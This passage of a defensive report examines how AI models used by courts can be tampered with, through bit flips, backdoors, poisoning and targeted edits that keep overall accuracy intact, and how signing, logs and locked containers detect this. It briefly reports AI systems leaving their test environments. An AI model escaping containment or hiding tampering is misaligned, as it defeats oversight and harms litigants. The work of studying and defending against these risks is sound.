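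Guo and colleagues showed that a simple check for absurdly large weights would miss some damaging flips. They allowed only flips that kept the altered weight within the normal range of its layer, which rules out values such as 32,768. In each of seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in BF16, one such flip cut the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from between 53% and 77% to 0%. Guessing would have scored 25%, so the damaged models had presumably stopped giving valid answers. Guo and colleagues report the best of three runs, on 100 questions, and the figures show how bad a flip can be rather than how bad it usually is.

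Storing the weights as 8-bit integers helped somewhat. When Guo and colleagues could change only the integers, one flip was still enough to bring six of the seven models to 8% or less on the same exam, and Gemma3-12B took five flips to reach 4%. But in Qwen3-14B they found only two single flips that could each push the 8-bit version below the level of guessing, compared with 40 for the BF16 version. Huang and colleagues likewise rank integers as the format that recovers best from random faults, ahead of FP16, 32-bit numbers and BF16. Still, Liu and Chen found that random flips wrecked the 8-bit version of OPT-125M in 26 of 500 trials, although most trials left it close to normal. Each bit had a 0.03% chance of flipping, which meant many thousands of flips per trial, but they traced some of the worst failures to single bits that could reproduce the collapse on their own.

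Court staff would easily notice much of this damage. After two chosen sign flips, Qwen3-30B-A3B responded to mathematics problems by repeatedly promising to help with the solution, and after four it repeated that it was a student. Damage to a text classifier is harder to notice because the classifier still outputs a normal-looking label. Galil and colleagues damaged nine such classifiers, based on the widely used models BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. Over the first ten attack settings, the classifiers lost between 70% and 83% of their original accuracy on average. Taken literally, the results mean that BERT's accuracy fell from 93% to around 16% on a task with two possible answers. This is far below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the flips may have reversed many answers instead of scrambling them.

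Fluent output does not guarantee that a model's answers are correct. According to *TFL* (2026), a paper on targeted bit flips, an earlier attack called SilentStriker makes a language model give wrong answers in natural-sounding sentences.

### Changes made to go unnoticed

A saboteur who wants to influence cases rather than break the system has good reason to leave most outputs unchanged. A short calculation shows that overall accuracy is then a poor guide to the effect of the tampering.

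In a hypothetical example, a court's classifier is right in 85% of cases, except in one group that makes up 2% of the total, where it is right in 70%. Someone then alters the weights so that accuracy in that group drops to 40%.

$$\text{before: } 0.98 \times 85 + 0.02 \times 70 = 84.7$$

$$\text{after: } 0.98 \times 85 + 0.02 \times 40 = 84.1$$

If changed weights lower a model's accuracy by 30 points on a group that makes up 2% of cases, and accuracy on the other 98% stays the same, total accuracy falls by 0.6 points (0.02 × 30). This holds whatever the accuracy on the other cases is. In a court that handles 50,000 cases a year, 1,000 belong to the group, and the model now gets 300 more of those wrong. If total accuracy was originally 84.7%, an auditor who tested the model on 1,000 random cases would expect 841 correct answers instead of 847. Two random samples of that size would usually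 differ by more than six correct answers even without tampering.

**Editing one fact or rule.** Researchers can change a language model's answers about one subject by adjusting a small share of its weights. The legitimate use is to update a model without retraining it. A good edit changes the answers about that subject and leaves unrelated answers as they were, a property that *AUTOLAW* (2025), a paper on legal compliance in language models, calls locality. Locality also helps a saboteur hide an edit. If a model were edited to give ten days instead of fifteen as the deadline for one kind of appeal, tests that didn't cover that deadline wouldn't reveal the change.

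*LeKUBE* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a legal experiment. Annotators from law schools wrote fictitious changes to China's Criminal Law and Civil Code, for example to the elements of an offence or its penalty. The researchers then put the new rules into legal language models by editing weights, retraining, or adding text to the prompt. The tests asked the models to recite the altered article, to identify which article a text came from, and to answer questions about invented cases whose correct answer depended on the change. Questions about unchanged articles measured locality, meaning whether the update left the models' other knowledge intact.

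Wang and colleagues conclude that existing editing methods fall well short of what legal use requires. One reason is the length of legal rules. An article of the Criminal Law averages about 136 Chinese characters, while the new facts in a standard editing test average fewer than seven letters, typically a name. This helps courts slightly, since rewriting a whole rule cleanly is harder than swapping one name for another. But a saboteur may not need the model to recite the false rule. Changing a single number in its answers could be enough, and that is much closer to the short edits these methods were designed to make.

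Someone can change a model's weights by continuing its training on a few examples, some of them false. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) describes an experiment with two language models that sort computer-security alerts. Before retraining, the models scored only 18.0% and 17.3%, but they never labelled the alerts targeted by the attack as harmless. After retraining on the poisoned set, a model could score much better overall and still fail completely on the targeted alerts. A court that compared only overall scores would mistake the tampered model for an improved one.

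**Backdoors.** In a backdoor attack, the targeted group is the inputs that carry a trigger. Researchers normally report two figures, which *BridgeHammer* (2026) defines as clean accuracy, measured on ordinary inputs, and attack success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger that get the output the attacker wanted. Even very simple models can carry a backdoor. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested logistic regression, the kind of formula many risk scores use, and a similar method called a linear support vector machine. Both were trained to recognise handwritten digits, with 5% of the training examples doctored. The table compares these results with a case from *BadJudge* (2025) in which the backdoor did show. The "judge" in that paper is a language model that compares answers written by other models, not a court judge.

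| Model | Ordinary accuracy before | Ordinary accuracy after | Success on inputs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 90.05% | 90.10% | 98.6% |
| Linear support vector machine, digits | 84.0% | 83.3% | 99.6% |
| Language model that grades answers | 78.75% | 53.8% | 95.0% |

The logistic regression got very slightly better at its ordinary work. Across all the simple models and settings in that study, the trigger worked at least 96.7% of the time, and ordinary accuracy on a second set of images, of clothes, fell by at most 3.3 points. A backdoor can also cause a noticeable loss of accuracy. The grading model lost 25 points, and with some other kinds of trigger it lost about as much even though the backdoor didn't work.

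Someone can also put a backdoor directly into finished weights, without altering the training examples. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) does this with image classifiers. One classifier's accuracy on photographs in ten categories fell from 97.5% to 97.3%. The same type of model, when sorting traffic signs into 43 categories, lost less than 1.5 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images, and the trigger redirected the classification of 70.8% of the images that carried it. *BridgeHammer* cites work in which flipping a single bit in a 32-bit weight installed a backdoor in some models.

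*FlipVLA* (2026) shows that the effect of flipping bits depends heavily on which bits are flipped. After selected bits were flipped, a model that controls a robot arm still completed 98% of its ordinary tasks, but only 9.86% when the trigger was in view. With a harmless distractor in view instead, it completed 92.73%. Random flips reduced all three figures to zero. Failure at every task therefore suggests a fault or crude sabotage, while a good overall score is little evidence that a model has no backdoor. If a trigger phrase occurs in one petition in 10,000 and the model gets every one of those wrong, total accuracy falls by at most 0.01 percentage points. On a test set without the phrase, it may not fall at all.

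### How far this applies to court models

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that alters the weights of a model for predicting judgments or drafting rulings and measures the result. The effects on judicial models have to be inferred from work on image classifiers and general language models.

Some findings from other models also apply to models used in courts. The arithmetic of a flipped bit is the same whether a model recognises dogs or sorts appeals, and the subgroup calculation holds for any model. The results on BERT-type classifiers should also carry over fairly well, because legal versions such as Legal-BERT have the same design and differ mainly in their training text.

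Legal researchers have done related tests with altered inputs. Raj and Devi (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Legal Judgement Systems*, attacked earlier systems for predicting judgments by changing the text of the cases, and none of the systems withstood it. In *Knowledge is Power* (2022), Legal-BERT changed at least 14.4% of its judgments in one such test, though under 1% in many others. It did especially badly on a task based on real decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. These tests did not change the weights, but if a slightly different text can change a prediction, the model was probably close to undecided, and a slight change in the weights could change the prediction too. I expect a legal classifier on real judgments to be at least as fragile as the general ones.

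The exact percentages for backdoors are less likely to apply to courts. A petition is much longer than the inputs in most of these experiments, so a trigger phrase could have too little effect on the classification. A classifier with dozens of labels may also be harder to manipulate than one with ten, as the traffic sign results suggest. But a success rate of 70% would often be enough for a saboteur in a court.

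The result on computer programs is the most relevant of these to systems that write drafts. Random weight faults reduced accuracy by about a tenth on HumanEval, a programming test, but by only a fiftieth on yes-or-no questions. A draft ruling, like a program, is a long text in which an early mistake can spoil what follows. However, the size of the effect on rulings is unknown, because there is no pass-or-fail test for them as there is for programs.

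It is also uncertain how changed weights would affect larger models. Guo and colleagues found no sign that larger models are safer, but the largest they tested had 14 billion weights, and the commercial models that some courts use through a vendor may be many times bigger. None of these experiments included a judge who reads the file before signing. A judge would probably catch a draft that cites the wrong party, but a wrong label that sends an appeal to the wrong pile is easier to miss because the judge who should have received the appeal never sees it.

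## Fixing the approved version: checking, hashing, signing and recording

To find out whether somebody has changed a model, a court needs an exact record of the version it approved. The court first lists everything that affects the model's output and checks that it is correct. Only then does it compute hashes, sign them and enter them in a log, because signing does not correct errors in the record.

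### What belongs to the approved version

Besides the weights, the approved version of a risk score includes the thresholds, the rounding method and the definition of every input, such as whether volunteers count as employed. For a text classifier, the other parts are the program that extracts text from a PDF, the rules for splitting that text into pieces, and the file of labels. If two labels swap places in that file, appeals on one theme go to the pile for the other, although no weight has changed.

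A language model also has standing instructions and settings, such as how random its output is. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer*, tested a program that scans computer code for security flaws and has a small language model explain each flaw in Indonesian. With the weights unchanged, shorter instructions seemed to raise the share of explanations that stuck to the evidence from 56% to 72%. But the 72% figure left out eight of the 80 explanations because they cited nothing, and the advice on repairs got worse in 12 cases and better in none.

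The court should also record the code, the version of every library (ready-made code that the program calls) and the type of machine. Recording the model's name instead of its files is not enough, because a name doesn't reliably identify the files. In Ghifiardi and Rachman's study, two models with different names gave identical outputs because they had the same weights. A name ending in "latest" can also refer to one file today and another next month.

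If thresholds and standing instructions are stored in a settings table, an administrator can export them to a text file at approval, and an auditor can later repeat the export and compare the two files. For a model on a vendor's server, the court can record only its own settings, the vendor's name for the model and the date.

### Checking the numbers first

The best check on a risk score is a second implementation. A programmer who has not seen the court's code writes a new program from the published formula, and both programs score the same invented people. If the results differ, at least one program is wrong. This check would have caught the faults in the Dutch probation service's OxRec software.

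The invented people should include a baseline person and a series of copies that each differ in one fact. With the logistic formula, a tester can then recover each parameter from the outputs alone:

$$b = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

Here p₀ is the baseline person's risk and p₁ is the risk after the one fact has changed. Suppose the publication gives 0.35 for unemployment, but someone has typed 0.53. The baseline person gets 20.0% and the unemployed copy gets 29.8%. The formula gives −0.857 + 1.386, or 0.53, and the tester can see that two digits have changed places. (The correct figure would have been 26.2%.)

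The tester needs unrounded outputs for this. If someone had typed 0.36, the copy would have scored 26.4% instead of 26.2%, and a screen that displays whole percentages would have shown 26% either way. It also helps to test values exactly on each boundary, such as a score of 20%, because programmers easily confuse "more than" with "at least".

A neural network has no written formula to check against, so the nearest equivalent is to run the developer's original and the court's installed copy on the same documents and compare the outputs. The court should then measure accuracy on its own cases, using labels that the developer has never seen. If technicians shrink the weights from 16 bits to 8 so that the model fits on a smaller machine, the new weights need their own test. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) cites research in which attackers prepared models that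 behaved well at full precision and badly after such a conversion, with a success rate of 88.7%. The paper proposes recording how much the conversion changed the weights in each layer, since an unusually large change in one layer may be a sign of interference.

These measures are unlikely to expose a well-made backdoor. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, advises organisations to inspect imported models in a separate secure area before training or using them further. Such inspection detects malicious code more reliably than malicious weights.

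The files that a court signs have to be the same ones that were tested. Ghifiardi and Rachman could not reproduce their own published figure that 57% of the explanations stuck to the evidence. Nobody had kept the individual outputs, and the run had started before the recorded version of the code existed. They now plan to record the code version at the start and end of each run and to keep every output. A court can similarly hash the files before and after the tests and sign only if the hashes match. Otherwise someone could swap a file between the last test and the signature.

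### Hashes and the manifest

The usual hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. The words "hello" and "Hello" differ in a single stored bit, but their hashes begin 2cf24dba and 185f8db3. No one has published a method for making a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one, so a matching hash is very strong evidence that the file is the same.

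A manifest is a list of files with their hashes. The example below is for an invented system that a court runs on its own machines to sort appeals. The hashes are made up and shortened.

| File | Contents | SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|
| weights.safetensors | The model's weights | 7c41…e09a |
| tokenizer.json | Rules for splitting text into pieces | 03be…51d7 |
| labels.json | The 30 themes, in order | e8f2…7b30 |
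| settings.json | Randomness; confidence below which a clerk decides | 91a6…c4f8 |
| instructions.txt | Standing instructions | 4d07…2ae5 |
| inputs.txt | Which documents the model reads | b35c…906e |
| sort_appeals.py | The program | 2f98…d1b4 |
| libraries.txt | Every library, with version and hash | 6ae1…08c3 |
| release.txt | Version 2.3.0, approval date, test results | d574…f62b |

If someone lowers the confidence limit in the settings file from 80% to 8%, so that clerks rarely see doubtful cases, the fourth hash changes and the other eight stay the same. A single hash for the weights shows only that something in a very large file has changed. For large models, Sharif proposes hashing each layer separately and combining the results, which would also show an investigator which layers had changed.

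### Signing with the OpenSSF format

A list of hashes protects well against accidents but poorly against sabotage, because someone who can change a file can usually recompute the list too. A digital signature makes such tampering detectable, because the signer creates it with a secret private key and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a signature format for models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works:

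1. The signer puts all the files in one folder and runs a signing command.
2. The program computes a hash of every file and puts the hashes in a manifest.
3. The program signs the whole manifest with the private key. One signature covers everything, so nobody can combine the weights of version 2.2 with the thresholds of version 2.3 without the check failing.
4. The program saves the manifest and signature in a separate file and leaves the model's own files alone.
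5. Whoever installs the model runs a verification command. It recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature.

The format also has a section for notes, but it was not yet supported in June 2025, so the example keeps its version number in an ordinary file, which the signature covers like any other.

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends signing a model during training and checking the signature whenever someone uploads the model, selects it for an application or uses it. That signature shows a court where the weights came from, but not that the court approved them, so the court needs to add its own signature after testing.

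A successful check can still mislead. An attacker can sign an altered model with a valid key of their own, so the person checking has to specify whose signature to expect. The public certificate also has to come from a trustworthy source. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* instructs users to download the model, the signature and the certificate from the company's own catalogue service, but an intruder in full control of that service could replace all three. A court would do better to obtain the certificate once, confirm it with the company by another route, and keep its own copy. The checking program also needs protection, since an altered one could report success every time. NVIDIA recommends comparing the program's hash with a known value before installing it.

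NVIDIA is the clearest case of adoption, having signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. These include a 131-gigabyte copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature lets users check that they have the copy NVIDIA published, but not that this copy matches the model Meta trained. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) counts Google's model-sharing site Kaggle as another adopter, but describes only a prototype that signs models automatically on upload. Red Hat's *Model Transparency* offers the signing tool as a technology preview. No court appears to have announced that it signs its models this way.

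### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

Someone with a legitimate key can secretly sign a second, altered version of the model. A public log makes this harder to hide. Sigstore, an open-source signing service that works with the OpenSSF format, records signing events in a log called Rekor so that anyone can check a model's signature against it, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*.

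Logs of this type usually hash their entries in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left at the top. Changing an old entry would change the top hash. Anyone who kept an earlier top hash can ask the operator to prove that the present log still contains everything the earlier one did. The proofs are short because doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to a proof. To prove that a log of a million entries includes a particular signature, the operator must supply about 20 hashes.

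Sigstore can also work without long-lived keys. The signer logs in with an ordinary account and receives a certificate that is valid only long enough to sign one model. The log keeps the certificate and signature, so others can still check them years later. An intruder has no key file to steal but can still attack the account.

A rogue insider can still sign a model in the company's name, and the log helps only if somebody reads it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore goes a little too far in saying that monitoring the log prevents an insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them. A court's audit office could receive an alert for every new entry in the court's name and match each one to an approval. If the court runs a private log instead, its administrators could replace the whole log undetected unless someone outside the department keeps the top hashes. Printing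 the current top hash in the official gazette every week would be enough.

### Who holds the key

The arrangements below differ in what they leave open to a dishonest insider.

| Arrangement | What an insider can still do |
|---|---|
| Unsigned hashes, stored beside the model | An administrator changes a file and recomputes the list |
| One administrator holds the key | That administrator changes a file and signs it again |
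| The key is in a device that signs but never releases it | Nobody can copy the key, but an authorised user can still sign an altered version |
| Two people must sign | Two people can collude, or the second can sign without checking |
| Only the vendor signs | The vendor's staff can issue an altered version without the court's approval |
| Only the court signs | A change made before delivery gets the court's signature if the tests miss it |
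| The vendor signs the weights, and two court officials sign the complete manifest | The vendor can sabotage the weights before delivery, and two officials together can change thresholds or instructions |

The last arrangement leaves the least room for tampering, because court staff can't alter the weights without invalidating the vendor's signature, and the vendor can't replace them after approval without invalidating the court's. OpenSSF signatures are separate files, so several people can sign the same model independently. The two officials should come from different departments, and the second should rerun at least some of the tests, because approving a colleague's work without checking it adds very little protection.

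Ghifiardi and Rachman propose a stricter division of duties for their own tool. One role proposes changes, another runs the approved jobs, a third keeps the test cases and grades the results, and a review board decides on release. Nobody on the board may be the sole reviewer of their own research. Separate accounts and storage permissions would enforce the division. They have not yet run the process.

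The key also needs protection. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* recommends keeping hashes and encryption keys in a secure vault or a hardware device, away from the encrypted copies of the model, so that one break-in does not expose both. Sharif suggests three levels of key. A root key that lasts for years signs the keys for each family of models. These family keys last for months and certify the keys that sign individual outputs, which last for days or weeks. Theft of a short-lived key does limited harm, but someone who steals the root key can forge everything below it.

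All these arrangements depend on the machine blocking files that lack the required signatures. An administrator who can switch off that check can load an altered file without a signing key.

### Version numbers, old copies and a file that changed by itself

Any change to a file in the manifest should produce a new version number, and nobody should use a number twice. People can refer to a version by its number, but the hash of the complete manifest identifies it exactly, because different sets of files have different hashes even if somebody gives them the same number.

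A valid signature does not mean that a version is still in force. If version 2.2 had a faulty threshold, an insider could reinstall it with its original signature, and the verification command would succeed. The court therefore needs a signed and dated record of which version is current, and the machine has to compare its own version with that record.

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* advises archiving an encrypted copy of every release in a tamper-proof location, and preparing to return to the last good version if an update causes problems or someone compromises the system. The copy should include the libraries used with that release, since the same weights may behave differently with new ones. Technicians should also practise restoring it, because an untested backup may well be incomplete.

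Restoring an earlier version corrects only future predictions. To find the people a faulty version has already affected, the court needs to know which version produced each prediction. The simplest way to record this is to store the manifest's hash with every output. Under Sharif's proposal, the system would sign each output together with the model version, the hash of the weights, the time, a hash of the input and a running number. A gap in the running numbers would reveal that someone had deleted a record. The proposal is one company's draft, which expired in October 2026, and Sharif wrote that no system in production signed its outputs this way.

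An accident in Ghifiardi and Rachman's experiment shows why a record made only at the start is not enough. In October 2026 they were comparing language models on 40 security findings, with three runs per finding. The models ran in Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. When Ollama loaded two of them for the first time, it automatically converted them to a newer format and rewrote their manifests to point to new weight files. As a result, Ollama used the old files for the first requests and the new files for the rest.

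The test program had recorded the hashes only before the run, so the original report listed files that were replaced partway through. One of the new files was identical to the weights of the comparison model, so that part of the experiment compared a model with itself.

Although this was not tampering, a court would have had the same difficulty telling which weights produced which output. A signature check before loading would have passed, because the files changed afterwards. Ollama could also rewrite its own manifest, so the court's signed copy has to be kept where the program running the model cannot write to it. Ghifiardi and Rachman now record the hashes again after each part of an experiment. They plan to do so before and after every response, and to exclude any response whose record is missing or has changed.

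### How Sinapses handles versions

Brazil's courts share a registry called Sinapses. The state court of Rondônia created it in 2017, and CNJ adapted it for national use at the end of 2018, according to *Mapeando riscos da IA no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro* (Caballero, Meier and colleagues, 2024). Developers train a model in Sinapses, and case-management systems send the model documents and receive predictions.

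CNJ's *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro* (2020) explains that several versions of a model can be active at the same time. The details it names for each version include accuracy, status and training dates, but no hash or signature. Versions of the same model may have little in common. For example, a model that suggests the procedural step matching a judge's text had one version based on word counts and others based on neural networks. New versions are also routine. When a user rejects a suggestion, Sinapses sets the document aside, a third person decides who was right, and the example can be added to the training data for the next version.

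Sinapses can produce a report on each prediction, with the predicted label, the model's confidence, the date, the classifier's name and the document itself. CNJ's list of the report's contents does not include the classifier's version. If the reports do omit it, an auditor could infer the version from the date when only one was active, but not when two were running side by side.

Much of the courts' AI is not on the platform. According to CNJ's *Ata N. 2429823* (2025), the national oversight committee heard in December 2025 that Sinapses had 55 registered projects, and that most projects were unregistered or had no plans to register. The courts mainly used generative AI such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models. In the same survey, 20% reported using personal accounts, which are unlikely to have an approved version, and 28% kept no automatic record of AI use in rulings. CNJ's Resolution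 615 requires case systems to display each model's version and Sinapses code, but it excuses courts from depositing models protected by intellectual property.

The committee wants to turn the platform into "Sinapses 2.0", a continuously updated register of technical and governance documents for both in-house and purchased systems. By December 2025 the project had a technical team and a budget. The register could hold signed manifests even where it can't hold the models, because a vendor can disclose a hash without disclosing the weights. The committee could probably require these manifests itself, since its 2026 CNJ rules let it set audit and monitoring standards for Sinapses. If a model runs on a vendor's server, however, the court could file the hash but not recompute it.

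## Running the model in a locked container, and what that leaves open

A signed manifest records which files a court has approved, but the court still has to make its machines run only those files. The usual tool is a container, which a machine starts from an image, a stored package containing a program and everything it needs to run. A well-configured container makes it hard to swap a file before the model starts or while it runs, but does much less to protect the machine it runs on or the copy of the weights in memory.

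### Layers, tags and digests

An image consists of layers, each of which adds, changes or deletes files. For the invented program that sorts appeals, the bottom layer might hold basic operating-system commands, with the programming language Python, the libraries and the court's own code in layers above it. Docker's *Understanding the image layers* explains that a layer never changes once it exists. When a machine starts a container, it stacks the layers and adds a writable directory on top. Any file the program changes goes into that directory, so the image stays the same.

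Locking the container protects the image better than it protects the running model. If an intruder edits the confidence limit inside a running container, the program may read the edited copy while the image keeps its original hash. Docker can also save the edited container as a new image, which an insider could then store under the approved image's name.

Technicians can refer to an image by a tag or by a digest. A tag is a label such as "2.3.0" or "latest", and anyone with the right access to the registry can move it to a different image. A digest is the SHA-256 hash of the image's contents, so nobody can point an existing digest at new contents, as Docker's *Image digests* explains.

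If someone uploads an altered image and moves both tags to it, the effect depends on the settings of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on many machines. According to Kubernetes' *Images*, a machine set to run "latest" by default checks the registry at every start, so it loads the altered image when it next restarts. A machine set to run "2.3.0" uses the copy it already has and downloads the altered image only if it has none. The court could then have two versions running under one name, and similar appeals might go to different piles depending on which machine sorted them.

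Specifying the digest prevents this. If the instructions contain both a tag and a digest, Kubernetes uses only the digest for the download. Docker then hashes the download and compares the result with the requested digest, as Remind's *Docker image digests* describes, so an altered download fails the check.

One tag can also refer to several images built for different types of processor, each with its own digest. The court should record the digest of the image it tested.

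Google Cloud's *Using container image digests in Kubernetes manifests* mentions as a drawback that technicians have to edit the deployment file, which tells Kubernetes what to run, for every new version, because nobody knows the digest until the image is in the registry. For a court, these edits are closer to an advantage, because an auditor can match each one to an approval. Docker is also testing tags that nobody can overwrite on Docker Hub, its public registry, but a court that uses them has to trust the registry to block overwriting.

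### Which weights the digest covers

A pinned digest can give false confidence if the weights are somewhere else.

| Source of the weights | Does the program image's digest cover them? | What else the court should check |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the image | Yes | Nothing more for the weights |
| Attached storage | No | The weight file's hash at every start, or the digest of a separate weights image |
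| Download at start-up | No, only the code that fetches them | The file's hash, before the program loads it |

Putting the weights inside the container image is the simplest choice for a risk score or a small classifier, but it is awkward for large language models. The KAITO project, which makes an open-source tool for running AI models on Kubernetes, reports that keeping the weights separate cut the build time for Falcon-40B, a model with 40 billion weights, from nearly two hours to minutes.

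Kubernetes (2024) describes a compromise in which technicians package the weights as a separate registry item and attach it to the container that runs the model. Kubernetes' *Use an Image Volume With a Pod* lists the feature as stable in version 1.36. In the version that Plainsight's *Mounting Model Images into Filters* documents, the container can read the weights but not write to them. The approved version then has two digests, one for the program and one for the weights. If a court pins the program by digest but the weights by tag, someone could still move the tag to different weights, and the weights are the more important part to protect.

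Downloading the model's parameters when the container starts is the weakest arrangement, because the file on the server can change between restarts and the container needs a network connection to fetch it.

Some settings are stored outside the container images. A risk-scoring program may read its thresholds from a database or receive them from the deployment file at start-up. Changing a threshold in either place leaves both digests unchanged, so the signed manifest should include the deployment file and the exported settings table.

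### Settings that lock the container

| Setting | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only files | The program, or an intruder who controls it, rewriting files in the container | Changes in memory or in a database |
| No administrator rights | An intruder in the program using administrator functions, some of which make escape easier | Anything the program's own account may do |
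| Signature check before start | The machine starting an image that lacks the required signatures | Changes after the start |
| Restricted network access | The program fetching other weights or sending case files elsewhere | Misuse of the connections that stay open |
| Separate accounts for building and deploying | One person building an altered image and putting it into service | Two people working together |

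Read-only files would have stopped Ollama from replacing the weights halfway through Ghifiardi and Rachman's experiment. Ollama would probably have reported an error instead, which is what a court should want. Many programs need to write temporary files, so technicians usually give them a separate writable folder. That folder should contain nothing that affects predictions.

Network rules depend on the system. A risk-scoring tool needs a connection to the case-management system and little else. An assistant that sends requests to a commercial model also needs a connection to the vendor, and none of the settings in the table protects the vendor's model.

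An administrator of the machine can switch off all of these protections. They are most useful against outsiders, ordinary staff and software that changes its own files.

### Registries that anyone can open

Oliveira and Fiser of the security company Trend Micro scanned the internet for registries that their owners had apparently meant to keep private. In *Silent Sabotage*, they report finding 8,817 that anyone could open without logging in. About 70% of these (6,259) also seemed to let strangers upload images.

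They inferred the second figure from the servers' responses and did not upload anything. But they cite an independent researcher who tried uploading harmless images and succeeded at 3,719 of 4,569 open registries, or 81%, so the estimate of 70% is plausible.

Oliveira and Fiser looked more closely at 3,579 registries and found 1,453 different AI models. Almost half were in ONNX, a common format for exchanging models, which has no built-in check that a file is genuine. Some belonged to companies that sell cities systems for detecting traffic offences and recognising faces. Oliveira and Fiser do not mention a court's registry, but tampering with a traffic model could bring many wrongful fines before a court.

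They also rehearsed an attack on a copy of such a system by downloading an image, changing the model inside it and putting the image back. A customer who requested the image by tag could have received the altered model, while one who requested it by digest would not have. They write that the companies' exposed registries were found before attackers used them, though this is hard to verify.

Requiring a login would have closed all these registries to strangers. Oliveira and Fiser also recommend blocking access from the public internet, logging every upload and signing the models.

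### Programs that escape their containers

Containers on one machine normally share the core of its operating system, and that core keeps them apart. If the core or the software that starts the containers has a flaw, a program may get out of its container and reach the machine itself.

Such flaws turn up regularly. In January 2024 the maintainers of runc, a program that Docker and many Kubernetes systems use to start containers, fixed one that could give a malicious image access to the machine's files (CVE-2024-21626 in the public catalogue of security flaws). In July 2025 the security company Wiz published another, CVE-2025-23266, in the NVIDIA software that connects containers to graphics cards. It could let a malicious image take control of the whole machine. Most large neural networks run on graphics cards, so the affected software is common on the machines that run them.

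Both flaws have patches, but these protect a machine only if its administrator installs them. Checking signatures also helps, since a court that runs only images it has signed is unlikely to run a malicious one. On a rented machine, however, another customer may run the malicious image. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so it isolates customers from one another more strongly than a container does.

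An AI system may also leave its container on its own. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* mentions two cases from the summer of 2026, in which the Chinese model Kimi K3 and a group of OpenAI agents left the closed environments where they were being tested. The risk is greater for a court assistant that can run commands or write and execute code than for a classifier that only returns a label, which has no comparable means of acting.

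### GPUThor: changes in memory despite error correction

A bit that flips in the working copy of the weights leaves the file, its hash and the image's digest unchanged. The standard protection is error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra bits alongside the data. The NVIDIA cards discussed here store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. This lets the card repair one flipped bit in the group and detect two, but three can defeat the protection.

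After GPUHammer, the 2025 attack that ruined image classifiers by flipping single bits, NVIDIA recommended switching ECC on. This was good advice at the time, because the attack caused only about 16 flips per gigabyte. In August 2026 the same University of Toronto group published a far stronger version, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). It caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte with ECC off on four workstation cards (the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000). A program with no special rights could take over the computer in about a minute on any of the four.

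The researchers could test only the A6000 with ECC on, because they had rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that gave them no way to enable it. In four sections of the A6000's memory, they recorded 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, and one that it "repaired" to a wrong value. The card logged this last error as corrected, and programs kept running with the wrong data.

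A detected error also does harm, because it stops every program on the card until someone resets it. The errors came about once an hour, and Lin and colleagues estimate that a cloud machine under constant attack would be out of service for roughly 5.5 hours a day. (The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) gives one error every two hours, based on 11 errors in a single section over a day.) The card had flagged itself as defective within 18 hours.

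Lin and colleagues also gained full administrator control of the computer with ECC on. The attack took about four days to prepare and less than two minutes to carry out. The Next Web reports this result for all four cards, but the experiment covered only the A6000.

**Some cards showed no flips.** These were the RTX 3080 Mobile, A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090 and A30, and the Ada generation of workstation cards. The test covered one gigabyte of memory per card, and the makers may have built in different defences that another attack could get past. A buyer can't predict the result from the specifications, since the A10 has the same chip design and type of memory as the A6000, which did show flips.

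The A100, a server card common in AI work, was not among the cards tested. Lin and colleagues warn that its error correction has the same strength, so a triple flip could still lead to a takeover. But nobody has shown such flips on the A100, and the A30, which has the same chip design, had none.

**NVIDIA responded** in a security notice on 21 August, four days before the paper appeared. Lin and colleagues had informed the company in April and delayed publication at its request. OSG (2026), a bulletin from a network that shares computing power among researchers, summarises the notice. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, now together with the IOMMU, a component that limits which areas of main memory a graphics card can reach. It also advises owners to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, review who shares a card, and use data-centre products where security matters more. A driver update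 alone does not solve the problem, and the Toronto group says fully solving it needs new hardware.

According to OSG, NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover. The experiments only partly support this. The attack that relied on detected errors worked only with the IOMMU off, but the single silent error gave the researchers control even with it on. This route is rare on the A6000, with one such error in four sections of memory, though the A5000 produced two triple flips in a comparable test with ECC off.

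The takeover is a bigger danger to a court than a stray bit flip, because an intruder with administrator rights can write any weights into memory and switch off the signature check. A silent, random flip would most likely hit something harmless, or damage one weight until the next restart. A test of the model's outputs may reveal the damaged weight, so The Next Web is too pessimistic in calling it "a wrong weight nobody will find".

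All of this requires the attacker to run a program on the same card. The risk is small for a court that owns its card and runs only signed images on it, but much greater for one that shares a rented card with strangers. A rented card may also have ECC switched off. *GPUBreach* (2026), an earlier paper from the Toronto group, found two cloud providers that disabled it by default on shared cards, probably because it uses about 6% of the memory and slows the card by up to 10%. ECC is still worth using, since most accidental faults are single bit flips, which it repairs.

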